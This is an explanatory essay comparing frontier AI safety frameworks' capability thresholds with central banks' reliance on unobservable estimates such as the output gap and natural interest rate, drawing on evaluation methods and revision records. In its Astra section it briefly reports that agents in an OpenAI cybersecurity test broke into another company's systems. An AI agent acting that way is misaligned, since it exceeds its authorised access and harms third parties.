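# Governing AI with thresholds on uncertain capability estimates: lessons from central banking

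## Capability thresholds and the unobservable quantities central banks steer by

A capability threshold is a written description of something an AI model could do that would make it dangerous without stronger protection, such as helping a person with ordinary scientific training build a biological weapon. The companies that train the most advanced ("frontier") models publish safety frameworks that commit them to test for such capabilities and add safeguards when a model has them. Testers infer a model's capability from benchmark scores, trials and expert opinion because they cannot observe it directly, and they may later find they were wrong.

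Central banks have had this problem for decades. They set interest rates partly by how far the economy is from its sustainable level of activity, which no statistical office measures. That level is a latent quantity, meaning that it is real but can only be inferred. The measurements people infer it from, such as an unemployment figure or a benchmark score, are called indicators. Central bankers have long acted on estimates of latent quantities and later learned how wrong those estimates were, so their experience is worth testing against AI thresholds. The parallel is an inference from two separate bodies of work, and it has to be justified case by case.

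### How a central bank decides

A central bank such as the US Federal Reserve controls a very short-term interest rate, roughly the rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. When it raises that rate, banks charge more for mortgages and business loans, households and firms spend less, and companies facing weaker demand raise their prices more slowly. A cut has the opposite effect. The full effect on inflation usually takes a year or more, so the rate-setting committee must judge where the economy stands well before it can see the results of its decision. Keeping the rate too low raises inflation, while keeping it too high causes unnecessary job losses.

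To judge which mistake is nearer, economists use a few benchmarks that can only be estimated. The output gap is the percentage difference between actual output and the output the economy can sustain without rising inflation. A gap of +2 means that output is 2 per cent above the sustainable level. The natural rate of unemployment, u*, is the unemployment rate consistent with stable inflation; unemployment below u* generally goes with a positive output gap. The natural rate of interest, r*, is the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation) consistent with stable inflation. A central bank slows the economy by holding the real rate above r* and stimulates it by holding the real rate below r*.

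Statisticians can count what factories and offices produced last quarter and survey how many people are looking for work, but they cannot measure what the economy could have produced without pushing up prices, because that output is hypothetical.

In 1993 John Taylor, an economist at Stanford University, tied these quantities to a decision in one line:

i = r* + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − target) + 0.5 × (output gap)

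Here i is the interest rate the central bank should set. Inflation enters the formula twice, first to convert the real rate r* into the ordinary rate that banks quote, and then to add half a point for every point by which inflation exceeds the target. The rate therefore rises by one and a half points when inflation rises by one, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after allowing for inflation. Taylor set both r* and the target at 2 per cent and measured the output gap against a steady growth trend. With these choices, the formula followed the Federal Reserve's decisions from 1987 to 1992 quite closely. A policy rule is a formula or stated condition, like this one, that maps estimates to action. Taylor did not want committees to follow his rule mechanically.

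Suppose that inflation is 3 per cent and the target is 2. One economist believes that r* is 2 per cent and that the economy is running 1 per cent above its sustainable level. The rule gives her 2 + 3 + 0.5 + 0.5, or 6 per cent. A colleague believes that r* is 0.5 per cent and that the economy is 2 per cent below that level. He gets 0.5 + 3 + 0.5 − 1, or 3 per cent. They have read the same statistical releases and apply the same rule, yet one wants an interest rate twice as high as the other. The whole disagreement comes from two inputs that neither can look up. (A common variant replaces the output gap with the distance between unemployment and u*, which exchanges one latent input for another.)

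### From threat scenario to safeguard

Frontier safety frameworks are much younger. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies with published frameworks, nine of which use capability thresholds.

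The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how the Forum's member developers set capability thresholds. Analysts either start from a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and trace how a particular kind of attacker might use a model to cause it, or start from what models can do and project how they might be misused. Both methods identify specific tasks at which a model's help would matter, and the capability threshold describes the ability to give that help. A model with that ability may still be fit for release, but the developer needs to show that its safeguards hold the risk to an acceptable level.

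Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before release. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability being tested. The results go to an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper study by outside experts or in a laboratory. The panel weighs all the evidence, and no score is decisive alone. It then recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

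The danger level, as used here, is the true capability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. The capability threshold is the framework's attempt to describe that level in words, and the trigger is the estimate or evidence at which the framework requires action. A cautious company can set its trigger below the danger level to leave a safety margin in case tests miss some abilities. Test results depend on elicitation, meaning the effort, tools and prompting that testers use to draw out what a model can do. OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what users may later get from the model.

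OpenAI went through the whole sequence in the summer of 2026 with a model called Astra. The threshold was "Critical" capability in cybersecurity, which a model meets if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached that level, and extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra did far better than its predecessor on that test too. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating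 system, and it broke into both through previously unknown flaws. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold.

The evidence was strong, but deciding whether it met the threshold still took judgement. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the expert assessments OpenAI described covered a browser and an operating system, so somebody had to decide that success on those was enough.

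OpenAI also had to use judgement in deciding how to respond. For a model at the Critical level, its framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI in fact paused some training for two weeks, after agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It held back certain larger runs for longer and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released Astra on 3 September with stronger protections against harmful cyber use. It planned to open the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first. OpenAI also warned that the new checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including that of people defending computer systems.

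### One danger, three descriptions

All three leading Western developers have a threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons, so this is a good threshold for comparing their wording.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its threshold at systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, such weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. This wording is from version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets its "High" threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, and applied the April 2025 version to Astra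 in September. At the end of September, it was still working on a revision to codify its newer practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.0 of its framework, as METR quotes it, a model reaches the first level for these weapons when it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026 on the company's page *The Frontier Safety Framework*, adds an earlier tier of Tracked Capability Levels. According to a summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels start proportionate assessment and mitigation once a risk becomes significant but before a model reaches the critical level, which makes them triggers with a safety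 margin, as described above.

The three similar-sounding descriptions could classify the same model differently. "Significantly", "meaningful" and "severe" are not quantified, and the baselines differ. OpenAI's is the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic gives no date in this definition. Anthropic and OpenAI assess what the model enables an attacker to do, while Google DeepMind must also estimate how much additional harm would follow, which depends on how many people would attempt an attack.

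*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found the same mismatch in cybersecurity, where a model can meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, having dropped the category in February 2026.

The companies also make different commitments for models that cross a threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards that meet its High standard before external release. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its existing safeguards, which include automated filters on conversations, access controls, paid efforts to find ways around the filters, and security measures. It also lists more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic adds that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so its rule is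 less fully specified than Taylor's formula.

The thresholds for automated AI research come closest to being numerical. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if the effective scale of AI training normally grows ninefold in a year, it would instead grow about 81-fold. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a similar test, which is met if a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace is sustained for several months.

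Expressing these thresholds in numbers makes them more precise but not observable. Applying Anthropic's requires estimating how fast AI would have advanced without much help from AI, a pace as hypothetical as the output an economy could have sustained. Well-informed people can disagree about the result. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the next day Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future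 models.

### What the law requires

Developers' duty to set thresholds began as a voluntary commitment. Sixteen companies made it at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. They promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated.

California has since made part of this compulsory. Under its Senate Bill 53, a large frontier developer must publish and comply with a framework that describes how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer chooses the thresholds, but the statute quantifies the harm. As Anterola and colleagues summarise it, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and likewise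 requires companies to mitigate such risks.

The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has more detailed requirements for the design of thresholds. Under the measure reproduced by METR, signatories must define tiers of model capability for each systemic risk, and may add other criteria such as risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. A developer whose model reaches the highest tier must therefore define another.

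None of these texts specifies how sure a developer must be that a model has crossed a threshold, and the frameworks suggest that most of the difficulty lies there.

### Why capability, and not compute or risk

Instead of estimating a model's capability, regulators could set a threshold on something they can count, such as training compute, the number of arithmetical operations used to train the model. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and Senate Bill 53 covers models above 10²⁶. A developer can calculate the figure even before training begins. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that better algorithms can put dangerous abilities into models trained with less compute, while some large models are harmless. The Forum recommends compute only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look.

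At the other extreme, a risk threshold limits the harm itself, as aviation regulators do when they cap the probability of a catastrophic failure per hour of flight. In the simplest version, which Anterola and colleagues use, the expected annual harm from one kind of attack is the number of attempts a year, multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the damage each success causes. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 1 per cent succeed and each success costs $5 million, the expected harm is $50 million a year. A model that doubled the success rate would add $50 million a year.

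Limits of this kind are the most direct way to control what people care about. But AI has very few accident records, whereas aviation has decades of them. Even the starting point for cybercrime is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues adopt an estimate of $500 billion in damage a year worldwide, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and present their other inputs as illustrative. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any numerical limit.

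Capability thresholds sit between the two. They track danger better than compute does, and testers can assess them without forecasting how many criminals will try to misuse a model. The Forum calls this an effective compromise. Its members wrote the frameworks, so its approval alone is weak evidence, but the reasoning is sound. However, these thresholds depend entirely on an estimate of capability, which nobody can observe.

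The table matches the parts of the two systems. The match is weakest in the third row, because Taylor's rule gives an interest rate for any set of inputs, while for most AI thresholds a panel deliberates and then answers yes or no.

| Part | Central bank | Frontier AI framework |
|---|---|---|
| Latent quantity | Output gap, u*, r* | The model's true dangerous capability |
| Indicator | Figures for prices, output and unemployment | Benchmark scores, expert attacks on test systems, trials with novices |
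| Rule | Taylor's formula, used as a guide by a committee | Capability threshold and trigger, applied by a company's own decision-makers |
| Instrument | Short-term interest rate | Misuse safeguards, security controls, restricted access, delay or halt |
| Harm to be avoided | Inflation if policy is too loose, needless unemployment if it is too tight | Catastrophe if safeguards come too late, lost benefits if they come without need |

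## What it means to estimate a capability that cannot be observed

To define a latent quantity, statisticians need a variable that no instrument records and an equation, called a measurement model, that links the variable to things people can record. They then estimate the quantity by finding the value that best reproduces the data when put through the equation. The estimate depends on the equation as well as the data, so two competent people can reach different estimates from the same data.

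### Inferring r* from output and inflation

Knut Wicksell introduced the natural rate of interest in 1898, as Holston, Laubach and Williams (2016) recount. More than a century later, Laubach and Williams (2003), in *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest*, could still remark that economists had given little attention to estimating it. Without its extra lags and minor terms, their model of the US economy comes down to two equations:

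gap now = m × (gap last quarter) − s × (real interest rate − r*) + noise

inflation now = inflation last quarter + k × (gap last quarter) + noise

The "gap" is the output gap, and m, s and k are positive numbers estimated from past data. In the output equation, a real interest rate above r* lowers output. In the inflation equation, a positive gap pushes inflation up. Neither r* nor the gap can be observed directly, so the economist has to estimate them together. Suppose the real rate has stood at 2 per cent for years while inflation has held steady. Steady inflation implies a gap near zero, and a gap that stays near zero implies that a 2 per cent rate neither stimulates nor slows the economy, so r* must be about 2 per cent. If inflation had kept rising instead, that rate would have been stimulating the economy, so r* would have to be higher.

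Laubach and Williams estimate r* each quarter with a Kalman filter. The filter uses the current estimate to predict the next output and inflation figures, then corrects the estimate by a fraction of the prediction error. The fraction is small when most of the error is probably noise. They also link r* to the economy's trend growth rate, and an earlier version of the paper (Laubach and Williams 2001) found that the two moved about one for one. A catch-all term covers whatever else shifts r*.

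Laubach and Williams call the resulting estimates "very imprecise", and the output equation shows why. Suppose, for illustration, that s is 0.1, so a real rate one point above r* lowers output by only 0.1 per cent in a quarter, and that ordinary noise in output is 0.4 per cent a quarter. An estimate of r* from one quarter's data then has a standard error of 0.4 ÷ 0.1, or 4 percentage points. Sixteen quarters of data would cut that to 1 point if r* were constant, but r* drifts, so older quarters are less informative. This calculation also understates the error, because it treats the output gap as known. Under Taylor's rule, an error in r* produces an equal error in the interest rate.

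### Inferring ability from test results

Examiners have a similar problem when they compare pupils who sat different papers. Their solution, item response theory, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question (or "item") from the same table of right and wrong answers. Its standard equation is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. If a is 1, a taker one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73 per cent of the time, and one two units above it succeeds 88 per cent of the time. An item that strong takers fail must be hard, and a taker who passes hard items must be strong, so a computer can adjust abilities and difficulties together until the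 predicted pass rates match the observed ones.

The equation also gives an exact account of saturation, the state in which models score so high on a test that it no longer separates them. Each item contributes an amount of information about θ equal to a²P(1−P), and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. For a test of 100 items with a set to 1:

| Pass rate on each item | Information per item | Standard error of θ | Items needed to match the first row |
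|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.25 | 156 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.46 | 526 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 1.01 | 2,525 |

Items that a model passes 99 per cent of the time carry about 25 times less information about its capability than items it passes half the time, so the standard error is five times as large. Items it almost always fails are just as uninformative.

A perfect score is worse still, because it gives only a lower bound on ability. Every increase in θ makes a perfect score slightly more probable, so the best-fitting θ is infinite. Astra's 100 per cent on ExploitBench is an example. The lower bound can still be enough to show that a model has the dangerous ability, if the items are so hard that passing them all requires it.

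The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a test with 1,000 questions of similar difficulty measures precisely within a narrow range, while one with 1,000 questions of widely varying difficulty covers a broad range less precisely, because it has few questions at any one level. The narrow test is better for checking a threshold, provided its designers know which capability level is dangerous.

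Estimates of r* have the same weakness as saturated tests. Output barely responds to a change in r*, just as the score on a saturated test barely responds to a change in ability. In both cases, the indicator may be perfectly accurate and still be of little use for estimating the latent quantity.

### Two scales for AI capability

Researchers at Epoch AI, a research group, and Google DeepMind applied this method to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat each benchmark as a single item and its percentage score as the chance of success:

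score = σ(slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))

In the previous equation, σ is the S-shaped logistic curve. The curve was fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together, so the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same one.

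The fitted equation does not determine the zero point or the size of a unit. For example, adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Epoch AI, which publishes the continuously updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, fixed both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an interval from about 152 to 158, and GPT-5.2 at 152, with an interval from 149 to 157. The intervals overlap, so readers could not tell from the index with much confidence which model was better.

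METR's time horizon replaces the inferred difficulty with a measured one. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, paid skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks against the clock, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Where nobody had succeeded under the right conditions, they estimated it. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted:

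P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Task length t replaces difficulty, and the model's 50 per cent time horizon h replaces ability. The horizon is the length of task that the model would complete half the time. The slope β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of about 15, which implies a β of about 1. With that slope, halving the length of a task doubles the odds of success, so the model should complete about two-thirds of half-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour ones. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, which is usually much less time than a person would take.

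In January, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval was wide partly because there were too few long tasks. As models approach the limit of the longest tasks in the suite, the estimate depends increasingly on the assumed curve. METR (2026) showed this in March by altering the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered record was strictly better, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the occasional failures on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it reached 50 per cent success at a shorter task length. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

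### One capability or several

A precise estimate is useful only if it measures the right thing. Construct validity is how well a measure captures the intended concept. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) offer a checklist for scales like METR's: whether the tasks represent real ones, whether one number each for ability and difficulty is enough, whether the outside yardstick (human time, in METR's case) means the same thing across tasks, whether it predicts which tasks AI models fail, and whether that relationship holds along the whole scale.

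Neither scale was designed to measure whether a model could meaningfully help a novice make a weapon. *Frontier Lag* (2026) lists five clusters of benchmarks behind the Epoch index: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field, so the index could understate the capability of a model specialised in virology.

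A threshold for help to novices is mostly about expertise that the novice lacks and the model supplies, but METR's time horizon is meant to factor out expertise, as METR researcher David Rein explains in AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, compares multiplying two-digit numbers by hand with solving a simple differential equation. Each takes a capable person a few minutes, though far fewer people can do the second. A scale based on the time experts need will rate the two tasks as equally hard.

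The help also depends on who receives it. Take a task for which the equation above holds, and suppose that a model's advice adds two units to anyone's ability:

| User | Chance of success alone | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Novice, 5 units below the task's difficulty | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| Trained scientist, 1 unit below | 27% | 73% |
| Specialist, 3 units above | 95% | 99% |

The novice's chance rises sevenfold, but only by 4 percentage points. The scientist's chance rises by 46 points, which is less than a threefold increase. Whether the help counts as "meaningful" depends on which comparison the company makes and on how many novices and scientists might try. In practice, advice would not add the same amount for everyone, because a novice may not understand an answer that a scientist could use at once.

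What a model can do also depends on its tools and how its abilities are elicited. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, points out that developers and users can improve a model after its release by building software around it or giving it more computing time, and that attackers can combine several models that each passed a safety assessment alone. Performance also varies across kinds of work. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. Making a weapon involves planning, reading, handling materials and noticing what has gone wrong, and a model may be excellent at some of these and poor at others.

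There is still a case for a single number, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, much as people's scores on different mental tests go together. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, Ho and colleagues' one-number model accounts for an average of 71 per cent of the variation in scores. The exceptions follow a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding test and worse on a visual one. A company can therefore use a general index to decide when to look closely at a new model, but not to determine whether that model helps a particular kind of attacker.

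"Meaningful help to a novice" can refer to many different quantities, depending on the user, the task, the tools, the time allowed, the effort spent on elicitation and what the user could have done without the model. OpenAI specifies the last of these by using the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. The published definitions leave most of the others open, so two evaluators can both follow the wording and estimate different things.

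### Whether a threshold needs units

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) raises the deeper objection that capability scales have no meaningful units. One degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the thermometer. Epoch AI hopes for something similar from its index, on which a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" at any level. Lewis replies that the equal steps come from the logistic curve used to fit the benchmark scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, for example, that curve makes a rise from 50 to 73 per cent count as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73 to 88. Another curve would space the models differently, and the data give little basis for choosing between them, since a version with straight lines fitted the scores just as well. If each benchmark may have a curve of its own shape, the data can establish only the ranking of the models.

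Time horizons have a real unit, minutes, but it measures human time. Lewis notes that METR put Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If minutes measured capability, that one update would have been a bigger advance than everything in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5. Taking logarithms, so that every doubling counts equally, gives more sensible results, but Nguyen and Fithian found that doublings are not equal either. They estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

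The objection is sound, but it matters less for thresholds than for graphs of AI progress, because a threshold requires only an ordering. Stretching the scale doesn't change whether a model is above the danger level, since it moves both together. Lewis accepts that rankings stay roughly the same. Central banks need more than a ranking, because Taylor's rule uses the size of the output gap to calculate an interest rate.

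Ranking models by capability is enough for applying a threshold only if the models fall into a single order, which they don't if one is better at designing an experiment and another at troubleshooting it. Testers must also locate the danger level in that order, usually by choosing tasks that only a dangerous model could do. A safety margin of "ten points" has no fixed meaning on an arbitrary scale, but a company can create a margin by setting the threshold at an easier task than the one it fears.

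Thresholds defined by the speed of progress do need units. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests for automated AI research both compare the current pace with an earlier one, which makes sense only if someone can say that two stretches of progress brought equal improvement. (A model's error in predicting text has natural units, but nobody knows how to convert them into dangerous capability.)

### Frameworks as measurement models

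Kasirzadeh argues that a safety framework is a measurement model, whether or not its writers call it one. In the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, test results and expert attacks served as indicators, the latent quantity was catastrophic risk, and the policy's safety levels sorted the estimate into ranked classes. Such a model must be valid, meaning that the classes track the risk, and reliable, meaning that different evaluators would put the same system in the same class. Kasirzadeh found that the policy fell short on both, partly because expert attackers can never try everything and partly because nobody had justified the numbers that defined a catastrophe.

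Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but the argument still applies. An explicit measurement model for the novice threshold would name the user, the tools and the baseline, and state the uncertainty of the estimate. It would also explain how each indicator relates to the quantity being estimated and over what range it is informative, so that a panel could not treat a saturated test as reassurance. A company could easily check reliability by giving the same evidence to two panels and seeing whether they agree. METR and Anthropic have in effect run this experiment on the threshold for automated research, and they did not fully agree.

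The main objection is that there is too little data. As Lewis observes, a test for humans may have hundreds of items, each tried on thousands of people, while the Epoch index has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models. There are even fewer trials in which novices attempt laboratory work. An equation fitted to so little data would look more precise than it is, and a panel may do better by weighing the evidence as a whole.

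Having little data is a good reason not to let a formula decide, but it is a weak reason to leave the reasoning unwritten. Laubach and Williams also had little data, but they published their equations and admitted that their estimates were imprecise, so economists could argue about particular assumptions. *Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams estimates of the natural rate of interest*, a working paper from Sweden's central bank, does this. Outsiders can rarely criticise a safety panel's judgement in this way, because they see the conclusion and some of the scores but not the rule that connects them.

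## How far central banks' real-time estimates were later revised

The right width for a safety margin depends on how wrong the estimates tend to be, and in which direction. The record of these errors covers only a few years for AI capability but goes back to the 1960s for the output gap, because economists can re-estimate the gap for past quarters using corrected data and knowledge of what happened next.

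Economists use "real-time estimate" for the figure available when the committee had to decide. The revision is the difference between that figure and a later estimate for the same date. To calculate revisions, researchers need snapshots of the data as they stood at the time, called vintages. The later estimate is uncertain too, so a revision does not measure the real-time estimate's whole error. But if later estimates are generally better, the typical error is at least as large as the typical revision.

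### Taylor's formula on the data of the day

Taylor compared his formula with the Federal Reserve's decisions from 1987 to 1992 using data published afterwards. Orphanides (1997), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, calculated what the formula would have given a policymaker at the time. For each quarter, he used the Federal Reserve Board staff's estimates of inflation and the output gap at the time, taken from the forecasts they had prepared for policy meetings. He then repeated the calculation with the data as they stood in late 1994.

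The difference between the two interest rates had a standard deviation of 0.58 percentage points and reached almost 2 points. The actual rate's quarter-to-quarter changes had a standard deviation of only 0.54 points. Predicting that the Federal Reserve would leave its rate alone would therefore have been more accurate than using Taylor's formula with the staff's confidential forecasts.

On average, the formula's real-time rate was too low, mainly because of the output gap. The staff had estimated that output was 1.25 per cent below its sustainable level, but the 1994 data showed it only 0.23 per cent below. Revisions in the year after a decision changed the formula's rate for that quarter by as much as 1.7 points.

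Revised data can also mislead people who study past decisions. The Federal Reserve seemed, on revised data, to have kept its interest rate below the level given by Taylor's formula in 1992, and some observers explained that it was offsetting financial "headwinds". But the rate was above the formula all year when calculated with the data available at the time, so those observers were wrong to think the Federal Reserve had been lenient.

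### Why the estimates changed

Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, applied eight standard methods of estimating the output gap to successive vintages of US output data and compared the real-time estimates for 1966 to 1997 with estimates made from the data of early 2000. They distinguished three sources of revision: statisticians correct the output figures, data from later quarters make it clearer where the economy stood, and economists change their model or re-estimate its parameters.

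Hindsight matters so much because economists cannot tell a slump from a lasting loss of capacity while it is happening. Suppose output has grown by 3 per cent a year for a decade and then drops 4 per cent below that path. If this is a slump, sustainable output is still on the old path, and the gap between actual and sustainable output is −4 per cent. If the economy has permanently lost capacity, the gap is about zero. The data up to that quarter are the same in both cases, and economists must wait a few years to see whether output returns to the old path. A statistical method can estimate the trend for a quarter in the middle of the data from observations on both sides, but for the latest quarter, which is the one the committee cares about, it has only the earlier observations.

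To separate the sources of revision, Orphanides and van Norden ran each method on the data available in 2000, but only up to the quarter being estimated. Any difference from the real-time estimate then came only from corrections to the data. For models with estimated parameters, they also ran a version that used parameters from the full period but only past observations, which separated the effect of re-estimating the parameters from the effect of hindsight. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) size of each part in percentage points for four of the methods. The parts do not add up to the total because they sometimes offset one another.

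| Method | Total revision | Corrected data | Re-estimated parameters | Hindsight | Quarters with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodrick–Prescott (a smooth curve through output) | 1.83 | 0.66 | none to estimate | 1.60 | 41% |
| Harvey–Clark (trend growth can drift) | 1.82 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 1.44 | 34% |
| Watson (constant trend growth) | 2.78 | 1.19 | 1.68 | 1.03 | 42% |
| Kuttner (Watson's model plus inflation) | 3.97 | 1.14 | 2.82 | 0.60 | 49% |

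For all four methods, most of the revision depended on observations that did not yet exist when the committee had to decide, and corrections to earlier data were never the largest part. Hindsight was the largest part for the first two methods. The Watson and Kuttner models assume that trend growth never changes, and most of their revision came from re-estimating the parameters, because growth slowed over the period and each new batch of data lowered the estimate of that constant rate. Orphanides and van Norden concluded that real-time gap estimates would stay unreliable even if the statisticians' first figures were perfect.

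For all eight methods, the revisions were about as large as the gaps. Five methods had the sign wrong in more than 40 per cent of quarters, so they were a poor guide even to whether the economy needed slowing or stimulating. Every method underestimated the gap around the peaks of booms, seven of them by more than 1.5 points on average. Adding inflation to the model did not improve the estimates overall, because the extra parameters introduced as much error as the extra information removed. The models' error bars were also sometimes too narrow. The typical revision to Kuttner's estimate was three times its calculated standard error.

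The errors also persisted, and the correlation between one quarter's revision and the next ranged from 0.80 to 0.96, depending on the method. This makes it much harder to reduce the error by waiting for more readings. Averaging eight quarterly estimates would cut the typical error by 65 per cent if the errors were independent, but by only 12 per cent if the correlation were 0.9 from one quarter to the next and faded steadily over longer gaps. A committee that saw the same slack for two years could therefore grow more confident in the estimate with little new evidence.

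### The natural rate and other countries

Estimates of the natural rate of unemployment (u*) remain uncertain even in hindsight. In *How Precise Are Estimates of the Natural Rate of Unemployment?*, Staiger, Stock and Watson (1997) estimated u* for the United States from data for 1955 to 1994. They fitted a line relating the change in inflation to unemployment, and took u* to be the unemployment rate at which the line shows no change in inflation. The estimate is uncertain because the points lie far from any line. Inflation rose after eight of the 13 years when unemployment was between 5 and 6 per cent, and after three of the six years when it was between 6 and 7 per cent.

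Staiger and his co-authors tested candidate values of u* against the data and kept those they could not reject. Their estimate for 1990 was 6.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.1 to 7.7, even though they had data for the following four years. Monthly data gave an even wider interval, and letting u* change over time did not make the estimate precise. By a common rule of thumb, an error of one point in u* corresponds to an error of about two points in the output gap. The interval from 5.1 to 7.7 therefore corresponds to a range of about five points in the output gap and about 2.6 points in the interest rate from Taylor's formula.

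Large revisions are also common outside the United States. *Output gap uncertainty and real-time monetary policy*, a study by Grigoli, Herman and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), covered an average of 176 countries a year from 1990 to 2007. It compared the first estimate made after each year had ended with the estimate made seven years after that year. About a third of the output gaps changed sign, ranging from 23 per cent in advanced economies to 39 per cent in low-income ones. The median first estimate put output about 1 per cent below its sustainable level, while the median final estimate put it only 0.2 per cent below. Revisions were 30 to 50 per cent larger in downturns. When the researchers tried to predict the size of revisions from information available at the time, they could explain only a small share of it. In Brazil in 2011, policymakers judged that output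 matched the country's capacity, but later estimates showed an overheating economy that needed higher interest rates (World Economic Forum, 2015).

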